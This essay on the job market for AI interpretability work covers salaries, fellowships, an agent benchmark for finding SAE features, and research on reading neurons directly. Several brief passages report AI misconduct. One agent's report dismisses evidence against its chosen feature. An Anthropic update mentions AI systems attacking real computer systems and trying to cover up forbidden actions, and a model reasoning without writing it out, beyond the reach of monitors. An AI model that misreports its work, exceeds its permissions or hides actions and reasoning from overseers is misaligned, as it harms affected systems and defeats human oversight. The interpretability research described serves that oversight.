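Stanford's *Interpretability Research Engineer (1 Year Fixed Term)* calls for interpretability skills more directly than any of the labs' advertisements. The university wanted a strong understanding of mechanistic interpretability and preferred candidates who knew attribution methods, circuit discovery, or neuroscience. It offered $126,810 to $151,461 for the one-year post, which has since closed. The top of that range is less than half the minimum salary for an interpretability engineer at Anthropic, which does not require new hires in that role to have any of this knowledge.

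So pay depends much more on the employer than on how specialised the skill is. Stanford may be a good place to build the research record that Anthropic wants from its scientists. But Stanford also required several years of industry experience, and someone with that experience would give up a lot of money to work there.

There is less evidence that ordinary businesses hire for these skills. Staff at Vanguard and IBM have published work on steering, so both employ people who can do it. But they may have hired those people as general machine learning researchers, and a paper doesn't show that the company would look for another specialist if its author left. Rakuten, which has an SAE in production, got much of the expertise from Goodfire. A bank that wants to monitor an AI agent could similarly buy a monitor, or ask an engineer it already employs to train a probe. Businesses could adopt these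 techniques quite widely and still advertise few jobs with interpretability in the title.

### What happens to trainees

Fellowships are one way into the field for people without an industry career. In spring 2026, Anthropic listed a general version of its Fellows Program and separate versions for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. No version was only for interpretability, though interpretability projects could fall under AI safety.

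A student who judges a fellowship by how many of its former fellows now work at a lab may overestimate how much it helped them. Suppose a programme accepts 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those 50 later get jobs at labs, a placement rate of 70%. The programme chose the strongest applicants it could find, and perhaps 25 of them would have got such jobs anyway. The fellowship then made the difference for ten people, or 20% of the group. A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who only just missed a place, since the two groups should have had similar prospects.

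Even that comparison would measure the fellowship as a whole. Fellows also get a mentor, contacts at a lab and often a paper, any of which may matter more to an employer than knowing how to train an SAE. A former interpretability fellow who now works on reinforcement learning has done well, but their job is not evidence that employers want steering skills. Surveys of former fellows probably also miss some of those who left the field, because they have less reason to reply.

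Results from earlier years may not hold for new applicants either. The first people to learn SAEs had few competitors, and labs were starting new teams. Now more applicants have similar projects, free tools do much of the routine work, and Anthropic is willing to teach the technique to experienced engineers.

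## Whether agents and newer methods reduce the need for specialists

Employers may need fewer people for this work in future. AI agents could take over much of it, which would reduce the specialist hours in each job. Researchers may also come to prefer methods that don't use SAEs, which would make part of the skill obsolete even if people still did all the work.

### How well agents find features

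Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, has said agents can now do much of the interpretability work people used to do. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since Goodfire markets Silico largely on its agent's abilities. Tan and colleagues provided an outside check in September 2026 with SAEScientist-Bench.

Ten agents each attempted the same 20 tasks three times. In each task, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, cats, tax filing or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and had to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write up to 64 test texts at a time and see which features were most active on them, or how active particular candidates were. It had no internet access and decided when to stop.

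Tan and colleagues then compared the agent's feature with one chosen by experts. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept, and a score of 100 means it is as prominent as the experts' choice. The activation score measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including hard negatives. The steering score measures how much more the concept appears in the model's writing when the feature is added. The table shows the four best agents and the weakest.

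| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that tell texts about a concept from other texts, but their features were only about half as good at making the model express the concept. Some of their work was careful. For example, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was strongly active on sentences about cats, then tested it on the phrases "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature was active on both, so the agent concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

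The agents often misinterpreted their own results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. When looking for a feature for descriptions of symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose one that was highly active on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible in its report.

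A simple rule that rejects any feature more active on the control text than on the target would have caught the first mistake. The second is harder to catch because the agent's report gave no reason for concern, so a reviewer has to look at the measurements and know which ones matter.

The low steering scores are weaker evidence against agents than they seem. The agents had a tool that could measure activations but not steer, so they had to choose features without testing them. Some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, which people had presumably picked because they steered well. An agent with a steering tool could discard features that have no effect on the output, as a specialist would.

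Agents are also likely to improve. Those that ranked higher on a general index of AI ability tended to rank higher on this test too, with a rank correlation of 0.8, and the test did not include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

However, the benchmark covers only a small part of a paid job. Every task supplied the concept, the SAE and the layer, whereas a customer usually starts with a complaint that someone has to turn into a concept worth searching for. Ho's remark and the benchmark results are therefore compatible. Opus 5 tested about 80 candidate features per task, which a person would find tedious, but a customer could not yet rely on its interpretation of the results.

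### The case for reading neurons directly

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the activation it receives, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the model's activations. It therefore works rather like a built-in steering vector that is applied in certain contexts. Neurons are already part of the model, so reading them requires no extra training.

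Most researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to be polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. SAEs were meant to separate those concepts.

Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation, which he had helped establish, was mostly wrong. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and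 cars, which share the V shape.

He argues that during training, neurons in language models mostly come to detect new things related to what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's output range, so a neuron whose two ends do unrelated things counts as two poles with one job each. If the two ends were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each end.

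The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks less specific when the weak responses are counted. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the 90% figure only as a rough guide.

In Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were judged interpretable. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer one. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether he now uses a more generous definition. Even if the 70% is right, about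 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons do not have one main meaning.

### What other tests of neurons found

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study of another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations. Agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

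A test that uses random text is easy to pass. A description of "Romance languages" might pass for a neuron that responds only to Portuguese, while hard negatives like those in SAEScientist-Bench would expose the difference. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

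Goodfire benefits if people believe models are readable, but others have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs for tracing how parts of a model combine to produce an output. Arora and Wu also helped build *AxBench*, on which SAEs steered poorly.

Anthropic published two studies from its fellowship programme in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts are unrelated, but in both the neuron adds "John" to the output. An existing automated description of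 when the neuron is active did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron that adds only one concept at a time could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, is more relevant to buyers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

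Product teams won't adopt a method just because it matches trained steering methods, since they can usually get better results with a prompt. A company with labelled examples would still train a probe for its monitor, but one still collecting examples could use neurons for a first version. The auditing result is the most promising commercially because labs already pay people to do audits.

### Objections to the neuron results

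Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for work such as *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a set of agents that split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, such as one cluster for causes and another for uses of prepositions. Cammarata might call some of these clusters offshoots of one job.

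Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody would discover this by reading the two descriptions separately.

Incomplete neuron descriptions matter more for some jobs than others. An engineer tracing a known fault needs only to find the neurons involved and confirm their role by changing them. Certifying that a model has no hidden plan would require a complete reading of the model, so better descriptions of most neurons would not be enough to sell such a certificate. SAEs would not solve the problem either, because they fail to reproduce part of each activation and their features can act in combination.

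Researchers are still developing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work by fellows on a new version that averages over turns of a conversation. The recent work on neurons concerns image and language models, so it doesn't yet show that SAEs are unnecessary for interpreting models of DNA or proteins. But the large employers don't seem strongly committed to any one technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team now judges its work by tasks it can test on today's models. A team that works this way will drop SAEs wherever a simpler method works as well.

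### How each change would affect demand

If neurons replaced SAEs, there would be less work for people who train SAEs but possibly more for people who investigate models. A company that uses neurons can skip the kind of SAE training that Goodfire did for Kimi K2 and start investigating a new open-weight model as soon as it comes out. It still has to run text through the model to learn what the neurons do. Some customers who could not afford an SAE might then pay for an investigation.

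The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. This is a sign of some demand for interpretability from a large buyer, but not of demand for SAEs.

Automation affects demand through the number of jobs and the time each one takes:

specialist hours = number of jobs × specialist hours per job

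Suppose a $1 million project pays for 4,000 hours of specialist work. If agents did 80% of that work, 800 hours would remain, and Goodfire would need five such projects to employ the same number of specialists. In general, the number of projects has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of the work that agents do.

| Share of the work done by agents | Growth in jobs needed to keep specialist hours constant |
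|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The last few steps of automation therefore matter most. If agents went from doing 80% of the original work to 95%, the number of jobs would have to grow another fourfold to keep the amount of work for specialists the same, even though agents would have taken over only 15% more of the original work.

Lower prices can produce growth like this only where price is the obstacle. A retailer whose prompt already works has no reason to use steering, even if it were free. The number of organisations that own a valuable scientific model may not grow fivefold. But frontier labs would probably order more investigations if each took less time, because they have more training runs and strange behaviours than their staff can examine.

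In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports a growing need at Anthropic to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

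Lindsey also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, people who read only what a model writes will miss more of its reasoning, and the case for examining activations will get stronger. Lindsey has a reason to emphasize his team's importance, but Anthropic is spending substantial sums on the work.

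Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI also suggests that agents have not yet replaced specialists. OpenAI has very capable agents, and Goodfire's platform automates much of the analysis, but Goodfire is still sending its researchers. A single new agreement is weak evidence, though, and the same work might need fewer people in a year or two.

Better evidence would come from comparing a vendor's specialist hours per customer and number of paying customers before and after a large fall in price. If hours per customer fell by 80% and the number of customers only doubled, total specialist work would fall by 60%. It would also help to know whether Silico customers renew their subscriptions without employing a specialist. If most do, the software is replacing specialists outside Goodfire.

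For the labs, the most useful figure would be interpretability's share of technical jobs, since the number of openings could rise just because the company is growing. A breakdown by experience level would also help. Agents are best at the searching and labelling that a junior researcher might otherwise do, so entry-level posts could disappear while total demand held steady. If interpretability salaries rose faster than those for similar engineering posts, that would probably mean automating analysis had created more work than it saved.

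### Which skills would keep their value

| Skill | If SAEs fade | If agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| Training and checking SAEs | Loses most of its value | Loses value |
| Labelling features | Old labels become useless, but the method carries over to neurons | Loses most of its value |
| Capturing activations | Keeps its value | Loses some value |
| Designing causal tests | Keeps its value | Loses value more slowly |
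| Measuring side effects | Keeps its value | Agents run the tests, but people choose what to measure |
| Judging whether an explanation is true | Keeps its value | Probably loses value last |

Demand for SAE training skills is most at risk because a team that interprets neurons directly doesn't need them. People who have trained very large SAEs could still use their engineering experience in other kinds of training.

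If SAEs lost their value, the labels for their features would too. Even now, these labels do not transfer well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Someone good at thinking of hard negatives could apply the same skill to neurons, but would compete with agents, which already come close to experts at this task.

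Working with neurons, SAE features, steering vectors or probes requires capturing a model's activations. Agents can write much of the code for this, but the work also involves security, private data and the limits of a live service, and a company is likely to want an experienced engineer to be responsible for those.

Causal testing does not require SAEs, and learning the basics takes little time or money. An applicant to Nanda's stream of MATS, a research training programme, spent about 20 hours on *do we need sparsity afterall*, which altered individual neurons in Gemma 2 2B without training an SAE. The applicant concluded that a sparse description was helpful but not strictly necessary for limited tests. A 20-hour project will not distinguish a candidate for long, especially when agents can run the same experiments. Employers will pay more for someone who can tell which control an experiment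 is missing.

Judging an explanation is harder to automate because a wrong one can be very convincing. Cammarata recognised the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. Such a quick insight could easily be wrong, but this one is believable because it also accounts for the pool table, the bullet train and the neuron's negative response to round shapes. A sceptical specialist would still look for V shapes that don't activate the neuron and check whether later parts of the network use its output as the explanation predicts.
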